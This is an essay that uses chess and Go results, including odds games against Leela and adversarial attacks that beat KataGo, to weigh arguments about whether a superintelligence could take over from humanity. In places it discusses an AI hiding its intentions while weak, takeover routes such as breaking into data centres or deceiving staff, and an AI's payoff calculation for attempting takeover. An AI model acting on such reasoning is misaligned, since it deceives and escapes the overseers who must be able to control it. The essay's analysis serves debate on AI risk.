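A rating summarizes past results. An early commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* said that there was nothing mysterious about predicting Kasparov's victory, because his track record shows that he can beat ordinary masters even though people know almost nothing about how he wins. This argument is hard to extend to AI because a superintelligence has no track record against humanity.

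Deep Blue's history supports the objection. Its programmers knew that it would try to win and how it searched for moves. They knew this just as well in 1996, when Kasparov beat an earlier version by four points to two. Despite this knowledge, they had to play the match to find out whether the machine was strong enough to win.

The record can come from other contests. Elo ratings predict results between players who have never met, because the players have opponents in common. If a new engine beat Stockfish in 90 games out of 100, everyone would expect it to beat a beginner, even if it had never played a person.

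For a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, the nearest substitute would be results on the tasks the conflict would involve, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and planning. A superintelligence would by definition outperform the best humans at nearly all of these. This supports step 4, but we have no equivalent of the Elo formula for combining such results into a probability of victory, or for weighing ability against numbers, weapons and control of the power supply.

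The companion site doesn't address this difficulty. It claims that the smarter an AI acting in the real world is, the easier it becomes to predict that it will achieve its goals. A huge number of games support that claim in chess. Outside chess, the claim nearly restates the conclusion that the comparison was supposed to establish, and chess results can't show whether superiority in games carries over to the world.

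### Does this answer the demand for a takeover scenario?

Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI would take over, and Vinge's principle is a good reply to some of them. A beginner who refuses to believe that Stockfish will win until somebody lists its moves is asking for something that no player of their strength can provide. Finding a flaw in one suggested sequence doesn't help the beginner's case much either, because Stockfish may never play it.

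But a sceptic may only be asking for a reason to think that a winning sequence exists. Chess players already know that checkmate is possible and that the two sides start with equal forces. If White has only a king and a bishop against a lone king, even the best engine can't win, because no checkmate is possible with those pieces. A takeover scenario can show that a takeover is possible. Experts can check whether each step is feasible, so the scenario can be useful even if it isn't a forecast.

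You can also rule out some outcomes without being able to predict the moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. Arbital's concern is a system whose real-world options people can't foresee.

People can sometimes predict more than the final result. A thought experiment on Arbital describes finding a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could see that it moved energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Instrumental convergence applies similar reasoning to AI. Someone can predict that a system will try to acquire resources without predicting how, although whether it succeeds again depends on its power.

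### Simple games and fortresses

Vingean uncertainty disappears when a game is simple enough. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies will draw every game, however intelligent the opponent is. The child already knows the best moves, so a more intelligent opponent can't find better ones.

Even when a game has been solved, people have to know the solution themselves to reliably avoid losing to a strong program. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, but nobody can memorize the proof, and strong programs still beat people.

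Chess is far too complicated to solve in this way, but it contains positions where the extra strength is useless. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces sets up a defence that the other side can't break. The post on Stockfish shows one in which White has extra pieces but can do nothing with them, while Black safely moves the king back and forth. The game will be drawn under the 50-move rule, which applies when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A person can see this quickly, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until it searches far enough ahead to find the draw.

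A reply to the post explains why the developers haven't fixed this. They accept a change to Stockfish only after many test games between versions of the program, and code for detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the complication. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a version that handled fortresses properly but was slightly weaker overall. Fortresses are rare, and a person who hopes to save a game with one must first reach it against an opponent that is otherwise outplaying them.

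### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A rare weakness matters much more if an opponent can steer the game towards it. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat it in 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

They trained their program on its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could also query KataGo's neural network to see how KataGo was likely to reply, whereas the beginner playing Deep Blue has no copy of it to consult.

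Their first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked almost every time when KataGo played without searching ahead, and the researchers stopped it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass. They then trained a new attacker, which found a better method: it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

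The attacking program is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily. The Elo formula fails here, because under it a player who scores 97% against KataGo should be rated about 600 points higher and easily beat any amateur. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

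Searching further ahead helps KataGo but doesn't stop it from losing. Search is usually measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. It learned to beat the original attacker, but the attacker started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. New attackers then beat all three defences tested in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024): more training on ring positions, nine alternating rounds in which attacker and defender each learned to beat the other, and a different type of neural network called a vision transformer.

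| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
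| KataGo, May 2024, training extended to newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same program, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same program, a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. But most of the new attacks were still versions of the ring trick, which a novice can learn to avoid after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot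 never exploits it.

KataGo's volunteers released stronger networks in March and April 2026. The tests by Tseng and colleagues end with the May 2024 network, so they don't show whether the newer ones have the same weakness. Writers still quote the original 97%, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does, but that figure is for a 2022 network with no defence.

These results weaken step 4 of the argument. Being much stronger than every human in ordinary games did not make KataGo stronger in the positions its attackers chose. The results also show that a surprising move by a strong engine can be a mistake. In one of the later attacks, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a beginner who assumed it had seen something brilliant would be wrong.

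But the attackers had large advantages. KataGo's network stayed the same while they practised against it, and they could lose as many games as they needed to. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known, unchanging attack takes few resources, so a program that learned from each defeat would be a much harder target. People might have similar advantages over an advanced AI while its developers still controlled it and could test copies of it, but probably not during a conflict.

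### Does a superior player have to be perfect?

The Stockfish post accepts that chess engines have blind spots but argues that these don't make anyone safe. Stockfish beats every human even though it misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. The post suggests that an AI could likewise take over the world even if people still solved some puzzles better.

Professional Go players take much the same view of their own game. Before a match against KataGo in July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He presumably meant normal play, since people had beaten earlier versions of KataGo with the ring trick. He won the match 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he had a two-stone head start.

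The reply is correct as far as it goes, because finding a flaw in a system doesn't show that anyone can exploit it to win. How reassuring the flaw is depends on whether people can try again after failing. If they had to find a superintelligence's weakness during a single conflict, most of their attempts would probably fail, and one failure might be enough to lose.

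## How large a handicap cancels superior play?

Elo ratings predict the results of games in which both sides start with the same pieces, but a conflict between people and an AI might start very unevenly. People own the power stations, factories, weapons and data centres, while an AI that had just turned against them might control little more than the computers it was running on.

Chess players can test how much a handicap matters by playing odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so a full set without the king is worth 39 points.

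### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tried to find how large a handicap would let him beat Stockfish 14 at its strongest level on the chess site Lichess. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which would give him roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game without a handicap.

When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering his own queen. He played safely and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

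Against a Stockfish without its two bishops, he lost, won, lost and won, so his estimate of a 50% win rate rests on very few games. Rook odds were far harder: he lost about 20 games before he managed a draw and played about 30 more before he won, a win rate of around 2%. At knight odds he lost every time. By the standard piece values, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but rooks usually stay in their corners until late in the game, so in the opening at rook odds he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms.

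titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight don't matter because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal's answer was that the amateur can win if he has an extra queen. He concluded that some shortages of resources are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an advantage of that size, and a less intelligent AI that they controlled might help them use it.

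He also quoted a warning from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that a handicap is worth less to a weaker player. Kaufman thought an extra knight was worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father started without a queen.

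### Perfect opponents and human ones

titotal's games measured how well Stockfish plays without a queen, and its developers didn't design it for that. Stockfish judges a move by the best reply it can find for the opponent. Write V(m, r) for the score an engine can expect after its own move m and the reply r. An engine that plays optimally, in the sense of game theory, picks the move with the highest value of

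min over r of V(m, r),

which is the score it gets if the opponent finds the best reply. An engine that plays exploitatively starts from an estimate P(r | m) of how likely this particular opponent is to make each reply, and picks the move with the highest value of

Σ P(r | m) × V(m, r), summed over all replies r.

Suppose an engine is a piece down and has two moves to choose from. After the quiet move, it can expect a score of 0.02 whatever the opponent does. After the risky move, it can expect 0 if the opponent finds the one good reply and 0.30 otherwise. Against a perfect opponent, the quiet move is better. But if a human opponent will find the good reply only 60% of the time, the risky move has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, six times that of the quiet move.

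The difference matters most in a lost position, where every move loses against perfect play. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Brunetti (2024) asked Kaufman about a position where one move gave up a rook at once and the other allowed a checkmate that was hard to see. Brunetti couldn't see why the second was better, since both lost. Kaufman answered that even a grandmaster might miss the mate, but anyone would take the rook.

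Kaufman helps run a family of programs that play odds games on Lichess. They are versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine about as strong as Stockfish that evaluates positions with a neural network. The first versions used an ordinary network with a setting called "contempt", which adjusts the engine's play for a weaker opponent. This worked well when the engine started without a knight, but badly when it started without several pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network seemed to "hallucinate" that missing bishops were still on the board. During 2024, volunteers trained new networks specifically for odds games. These networks were more familiar with the positions and also better at creating problems for the opponent, so the results don't show which improvement mattered more.

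Some of what the odds programs do would work against any opponent. A forum user suggested that they play the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest and would do worse against other engines. Kaufman (2025) disagreed in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, arguing that it's better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4 whoever the opponent is, so the side with fewer pieces should usually avoid even exchanges. The same reasoning supports titotal's method of trading pieces when ahead.

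### Grandmasters with an extra knight

The table lists the main results. A time limit of 3'+2" gives each player three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Games this fast are called blitz.

| Human side | Date | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Score (human–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | knight | 5'+3", later 3'+2" and 3'+1" | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | knight | 10'+5" at first, later 3'+2" | 4.5–9.5 |
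| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | knight | 60'+30" | 4.5–3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | knight | 3'+2" | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | knight | 3'+2" | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | mid-2025 | rook | 3'+2" | 4.5–9.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | rook | 90'+30" | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | queen for a knight | 3'+1" | 20–14 |

Most of these figures come from Leela's own team, although the games are public. An article in the newspaper VnExpress, *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, gives the same scores for Navara, Liang and Benjamin.

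Navara prepared thoroughly for his games against the early version, which used the contempt setting. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara played through more than 250 of the program's games and drew up five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens, keep the position quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. He won the first two games so easily that he shortened the time limit to give Leela a better chance. He then lost one game at three minutes plus two seconds per move and another at three minutes plus one second per move.

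Liang had almost exactly the same rating as Navara but faced one of the new networks, so their two matches are a fair but small test of the new training. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports the games at 3'+2" separately. Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 in these, and Liang scored 2 out of 10. By the Elo formula, the newer program performed about 430 points better with the same piece missing and the same time limit. Liang won one of his four slower games and drew the other three.

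A grandmaster with more time can still lose to an engine giving knight odds. Before the Liang match, Aleksandr Lenderman played 18 unofficial games against a new network, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. He won two, drew two and lost 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The best earlier result by an engine giving knight odds to grandmasters at that speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

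Benjamin did win with an hour on his clock, although he was 60 and rated more than 200 points below Navara and Liang. He won the first two games by keeping the position closed, with the pawns locked together. Later he had winning chances in at least two games but repeated moves to draw and protect his lead. The final score therefore probably overstates how well Leela played.

After the third game, Leela's operators raised the number of positions it could examine per move from 20,000 to 30,000, and it won the rest of the match 3–2. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass et al., 2025), Kaufman acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. Even with the higher limit, Leela took only about a second and a half per move.

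Nobody in the world's top fifty has done well at knight odds in blitz. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, drew one of nine games and lost the rest. Nakamura won his first game, then drew two of the next 15 and lost the others. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, called Nakamura's result much better than usual, because top-fifty players had previously scored 4%, without a win, in 80 games against the same version of LeelaKnightOdds. He thought the match would be about even if Nakamura had ten minutes per game plus five seconds per move. Nakamura tried rook odds a few weeks later, and the larger handicap helped him less than he had expected.

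### A rook ahead, with ninety minutes

Short time limits don't seem to be the only reason strong players lose at rook odds, since Leela also won most of the rook-odds games at a slower event. On 29 November 2025, 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played Leela over the internet for prize money, with 90 minutes each and 30 seconds added per move. Of the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

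Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* turns this into a performance rating, which is the rating that would make the score exactly what the Elo formula predicts. Leela scored 18 + 8/2 = 22 points out of 31, and its opponents had an average rating of 2166. Its performance was therefore

2166 + 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 2166 + 155 = 2321.

The world chess federation's third-highest title, FIDE Master, requires a rating of 2300. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 31 games, and its 95% margin runs from roughly 2220 to 2460. It may also be a little low, because most of the players were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

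Leela played up to 12 of these games at once on a home computer. It usually won with complicated tactics that a master could have worked out with enough time, but that its opponent eventually missed. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage based on a comparison with Stockfish. No opponent won with less than 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%.

A candidate master who blogs as ArnieChipmunk needed almost 100 attempts to beat the rook-odds program. titotal, a far weaker player, had needed about 50 against Stockfish. Their conditions weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that Stockfish was a much easier opponent.

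Time still makes a large difference. In blitz at rook odds, Leela has a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters from the top fifty, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The team estimates that an even match in slow chess would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. But in Jerusalem the humans had 90 minutes while Leela kept moving at blitz speed, so its handicap included time as well as a rook.

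### A queen for a knight

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. This leaves Leela six points of material behind, the same deficit as when titotal broke even against Stockfish playing without bishops.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, when each player had three minutes and no added time per move, so Kaufman added a second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the new time limit. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead. He had a losing record on his first day, and he said that earlier practice against the queen-odds program had helped him. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. It often steered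 the game into closed positions where the human could hardly make progress without giving back some of the extra material, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were only about a piece ahead.

A second challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with Leela playing without both knights and the human limited to three minutes per game, with no time added per move. The prize was for the first player with at least ten wins and more wins than losses. Kaufman expected that winning it would again take someone of about 2700 strength, although an international master had recently beaten the program convincingly in test games with an extra second per move.

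Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make silly mistakes at that speed, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that long games make undetected cheating easier and that few titled players would give up the time for a small prize. He accepted that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred points in slow games. Whittington's objection is fair about the blitz results, but it doesn't explain the results in Jerusalem, where people had far more time than he asked for.

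### What is a queen worth outside chess?

titotal was right that a large enough handicap beats superior play. Even the queen-odds program loses to strong players who have a little time to think. What he misjudged was the size of the handicap, because he had tested it on an engine that was poor at playing from behind. Leela's team rates the queen-odds program at between 2000 and 2700 on Lichess, depending on the time limit. titotal's Lichess rating for games of moderate length was 1600. Against an opponent rated 2000, the Elo formula would give him about one point in eleven games, compared with the nine out of ten he scored against Stockfish.

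This should worry anyone who wants to rely on humanity's head start. In titotal's games, a certain advantage seemed safe, but within two years better training had made it unsafe for a player of his strength. Testing today's AI systems with few resources could mislead people in the same way if nobody had yet trained those systems for such situations.

One participant in Whittington's thread argued that an engine giving queen-for-knight odds can't win or even draw unless the human blunders. That is true of a position this bad, and no amount of intelligence would let Leela win or draw against someone who played perfectly. In practice, though, masters with an extra rook and 90 minutes still made enough mistakes to lose most of their games.

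In a conflict with an AI, people also probably wouldn't have the extra time that helped them in slow chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time benefits the weaker player much more than the side giving odds. So a player who can win slow games at some handicap has a "fair time control", a speed at which the two sides are even. In Benjamin's match the human had an hour and the machine about a second per move. One of titotal's readers pointed out that a real AI would think much faster than people, so the humans might be short of time.

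titotal said himself that his experiment reveals very little about what would count as a queen in a real conflict. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since human generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. He listed several things that chess lacks and that he thought would favour the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology and betrayal. He also thought the imbalance could be enormous if people caught an AI early, with the world's armies against it and its computers still dependent on human electricity. It is hard, he wrote, to outthink a missile heading for your server farm.

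Another reader answered that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. In an odds game, both players see which pieces are missing before the first move, and the stronger player can't delay the game to collect more. An AI that could hide its intentions might also be able to hide its weakness and wait until it was stronger. The size of its initial handicap would then matter less than whether anyone noticed the AI in time.

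Even in chess, the value of a piece isn't fixed. After Jerusalem, Leela's team valued a missing rook at about 4 points instead of the usual 5, and a missing queen at about 8, because the usual values describe endgames. They could revise these numbers because they had hundreds of thousands of games to learn from. Nobody has comparable evidence for estimating how large an advantage control of the electricity supply would be.

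## Does superiority at games carry over to the wider world?

Leela's team could put a value on a missing rook because every game of chess has the same rules and the same goal. A conflict between people and an AI would have no fixed rules or goal. Chess players also see the whole board, face a single opponent and can practice endlessly. The absence of these five features sometimes helps the better player and sometimes hurts them.

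### What chess has and the world lacks

The rules of chess limit even the best engine to a few dozen legal moves at a time. Outside chess, someone can invent a weapon, forge an order or bribe a guard. This freedom mostly helps the more capable side, which is more likely to find a move that nobody else has considered. But people facing a more capable AI have the same freedom, and they start with more power to use it. For example, they can cut off a computer's electricity, which a chess player isn't allowed to do to Stockfish.

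Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go, for example, both players can always see every piece. Hiding information doesn't necessarily save the weaker side. Programs have beaten leading professionals at two-player poker since 2017 and at six-player poker since 2019. But in poker, the hidden possibilities can be listed. A player with two cards in hand knows that a single opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs, and can give each pair a probability. A general has no such list of what an enemy might be hiding. Intelligence helps people draw conclusions from facts, but it can't supply facts that nobody has collected. Secrecy therefore helps whichever side hides things better, which could be the AI or the people guarding it.

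Unlike in a two-player game, weaker parties facing a stronger one can combine against it. But a capable party can turn its opponents against each other or recruit some of them.

A clear goal makes chess programs much easier to improve, because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Nobody can score a ten-year business plan until most of the ten years have passed, so training an AI to make such plans is harder. Once a conflict has begun, though, an AI with one definite goal might have an advantage over billions of people who want different things.

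Outside games, the lack of practice hinders an AI most. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody can learn to stage a coup that way, by attempting it a million times and keeping whatever worked. But some real tasks do allow a kind of replay. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, companies that build AI forecasters can wipe a system's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and ask it to predict events whose outcomes they already know. Human forecasters can't do this because they can't choose to forget what happened.

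### People with AI on their side

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, consider games a misleading guide to what AI could do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real-world tasks depend on fast calculation. When speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

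They expect AI to leave people far behind at relatively few tasks, because many outcomes depend partly on chance and trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. A simple scoring rule illustrates this. Suppose an event has a probability p of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability f. The penalty is the square of the difference between f and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is then

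p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the same for every forecaster. If p is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.21 and one who says 0.6 gets 0.22, so a superintelligence could hardly improve on either.

But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half of the events that look 70% likely to people really have a 90% chance and the other half 50%, and that a better-informed forecaster can tell which are which. That forecaster's average error is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Part of the error that looked unavoidable came from missing information, so an AI that could read and check far more than people do might still have plenty of room to improve on their forecasts.

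In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at tasks where someone can judge the result fairly soon, such as designing a bridge or winning a chess game. They expect a much smaller advantage in leading a country or a large company, because over a long period, chance events and other people's reactions build up until an elaborate plan does little better than a rule of thumb.

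Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. The human can ask the advisers to explain how each step would improve something measurable, such as market share. The AI chief executive might choose a strategy that resembles a queen sacrifice, with no explanation except an enormous tree of moves and replies. They doubt that such strategies would work in an unpredictable world, so they don't expect the AI firm to have much of an advantage. A hostile AI would be in a similar position, since it would face people equipped with AI of their own.

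Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests as part of their evidence. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

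The scores don't support a conclusion that strong. Chief executives of the smallest companies in the data averaged only about 0.4, so those who ran bigger organizations tended to score higher. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offers another explanation for the gap between executives and doctors. Companies may accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma, even if intelligence is very useful to a leader. The data also cover only ordinary differences between people, so they can't show how much a far larger advantage would help.

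Chess is a discouraging precedent for teams of people and machines. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human with an engine could consistently beat an engine alone. Engines became much stronger in 2017, when the program AlphaZero appeared. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for human-engine teams since then, and they presume that the human no longer adds anything. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a human chess player can now hardly do better than defer to the machine. Both pairs of critics therefore depend on the wider world differing from chess in a way that keeps the human useful.

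One such difference may be how hard it is to learn long plans. Suppose each step of a plan carries a 1% risk of a dead end, and an AI in training gets a reward only if it reaches the final step. It will finish a 100-step plan in about 37% of attempts, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000. A chess program can also go back to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do after a failed product launch.

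### How far ahead can anyone see?

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits some abilities, however intelligent the predictor is. In weather forecasting, their standard example, detailed simulations are useful for about ten days, after which they are less accurate than historical averages for the same place.

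In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, according to AI Impacts. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, roughly a tenth of a nanometre, would then be about 2.4 centimetres, which is as large as a disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

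Chaos might also make people harder to manipulate. An AI could in theory simulate someone's brain, try thousands of sentences on the simulation and use the one that worked best. But neurons can behave chaotically, and when they do, even an extremely accurate simulation stops matching the real brain within about a second. Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, though they say nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

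This is a strong argument against one kind of takeover story. In the version that AI Impacts calls ridiculous, an AI in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. Nobody could predict such a chain, because it would pass through too many chaotic systems.

### Steering instead of predicting

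A plan can work without long-range prediction. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that the more control someone has over events, the less accurately they need to forecast them. A driver can correct the steering after each gust of wind without having predicted it. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

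In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another commenter pointed out that steering a chaotic system takes continual intervention, so anyone who loses contact with the system loses control of it. An AI that relied on such steering would therefore have to keep watching and acting, which would give people more chances to notice it.

People face the same limits as machines, and a player needs only to predict better than the opponent. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a forum post, says that chaos would limit a superintelligence but wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity. Even AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

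Another reply is that a wider choice of actions leaves more room for skill, as chess does compared with noughts and crosses. The world offers far more possible actions than chess, so the gap between the best player and the rest might be wider still. This doesn't always follow. In pinball, the ball can take endless paths across the table, but a player can't use most of them because nobody can predict where they lead.

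An AI might also be able to choose which contest to enter. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may become excellent at hacking and technical research, but reply that these are jobs for engineers rather than leaders. Yet a party that could break into any computer might not need a better ten-year strategy than its opponents. A reader of their essay argued similarly that an AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. They don't have to show this, since they claim only that the evidence doesn't favour a takeover. But the reader's point does show that diminishing returns in most areas wouldn't make people safe.

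### Would a takeover have to be easy?

Classic arguments for AI risk often assume that a superintelligence could take over as easily as Stockfish beats a beginner, with almost no chance of failing and by many routes. Such an AI would have little to lose by trying, so even a mild preference for more power could motivate it. If its training had left it unwilling to use some routes, it could use another.

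The calculation changes if the AI might fail. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, peaceful cooperation at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. It should then prefer cooperation unless an attempt has more than a 60% chance of success. If people raised the value of cooperation to 80, the AI would need a chance above 80%. Safeguards also matter more if there are only a few routes to a takeover, such as breaking into data centres or deceiving staff, because people can concentrate on guarding those.

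So doubts about the capability claim are also a reason to doubt the motive claim for AI systems that aren't far ahead of people. These doubts are less reassuring about later systems, which might have a better chance of succeeding.

### Grandmasters at a guessing game

Chess skill might reflect general strategic ability. One way to test this is to have chess players play a different strategic game, such as the "beauty contest", named after Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition. In the usual version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 33. If everyone worked this out and chose 33, the best choice would be 22, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0. People usually stop after a step or two, so playing well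 requires judging how far the others will go.

*Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares* describes a beauty contest, a number-guessing game, played by more than 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to some of the best in the world. Grandmasters behaved very much like other people, even when they played only against opponents of about their own strength. The researchers concluded that the players' skills were specific to chess.

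This result is good evidence that success at one game doesn't imply general strategic ability, at least in humans. It doesn't refute the capability claim, because a superintelligence by definition has abilities far beyond chess.

### AI against professional persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions can be tested. Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about persuasion, which they compared to trying to get a dog to part with a bone.

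Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

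| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters still lost after about another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. Its average reply was 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as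 well as accurate ones.

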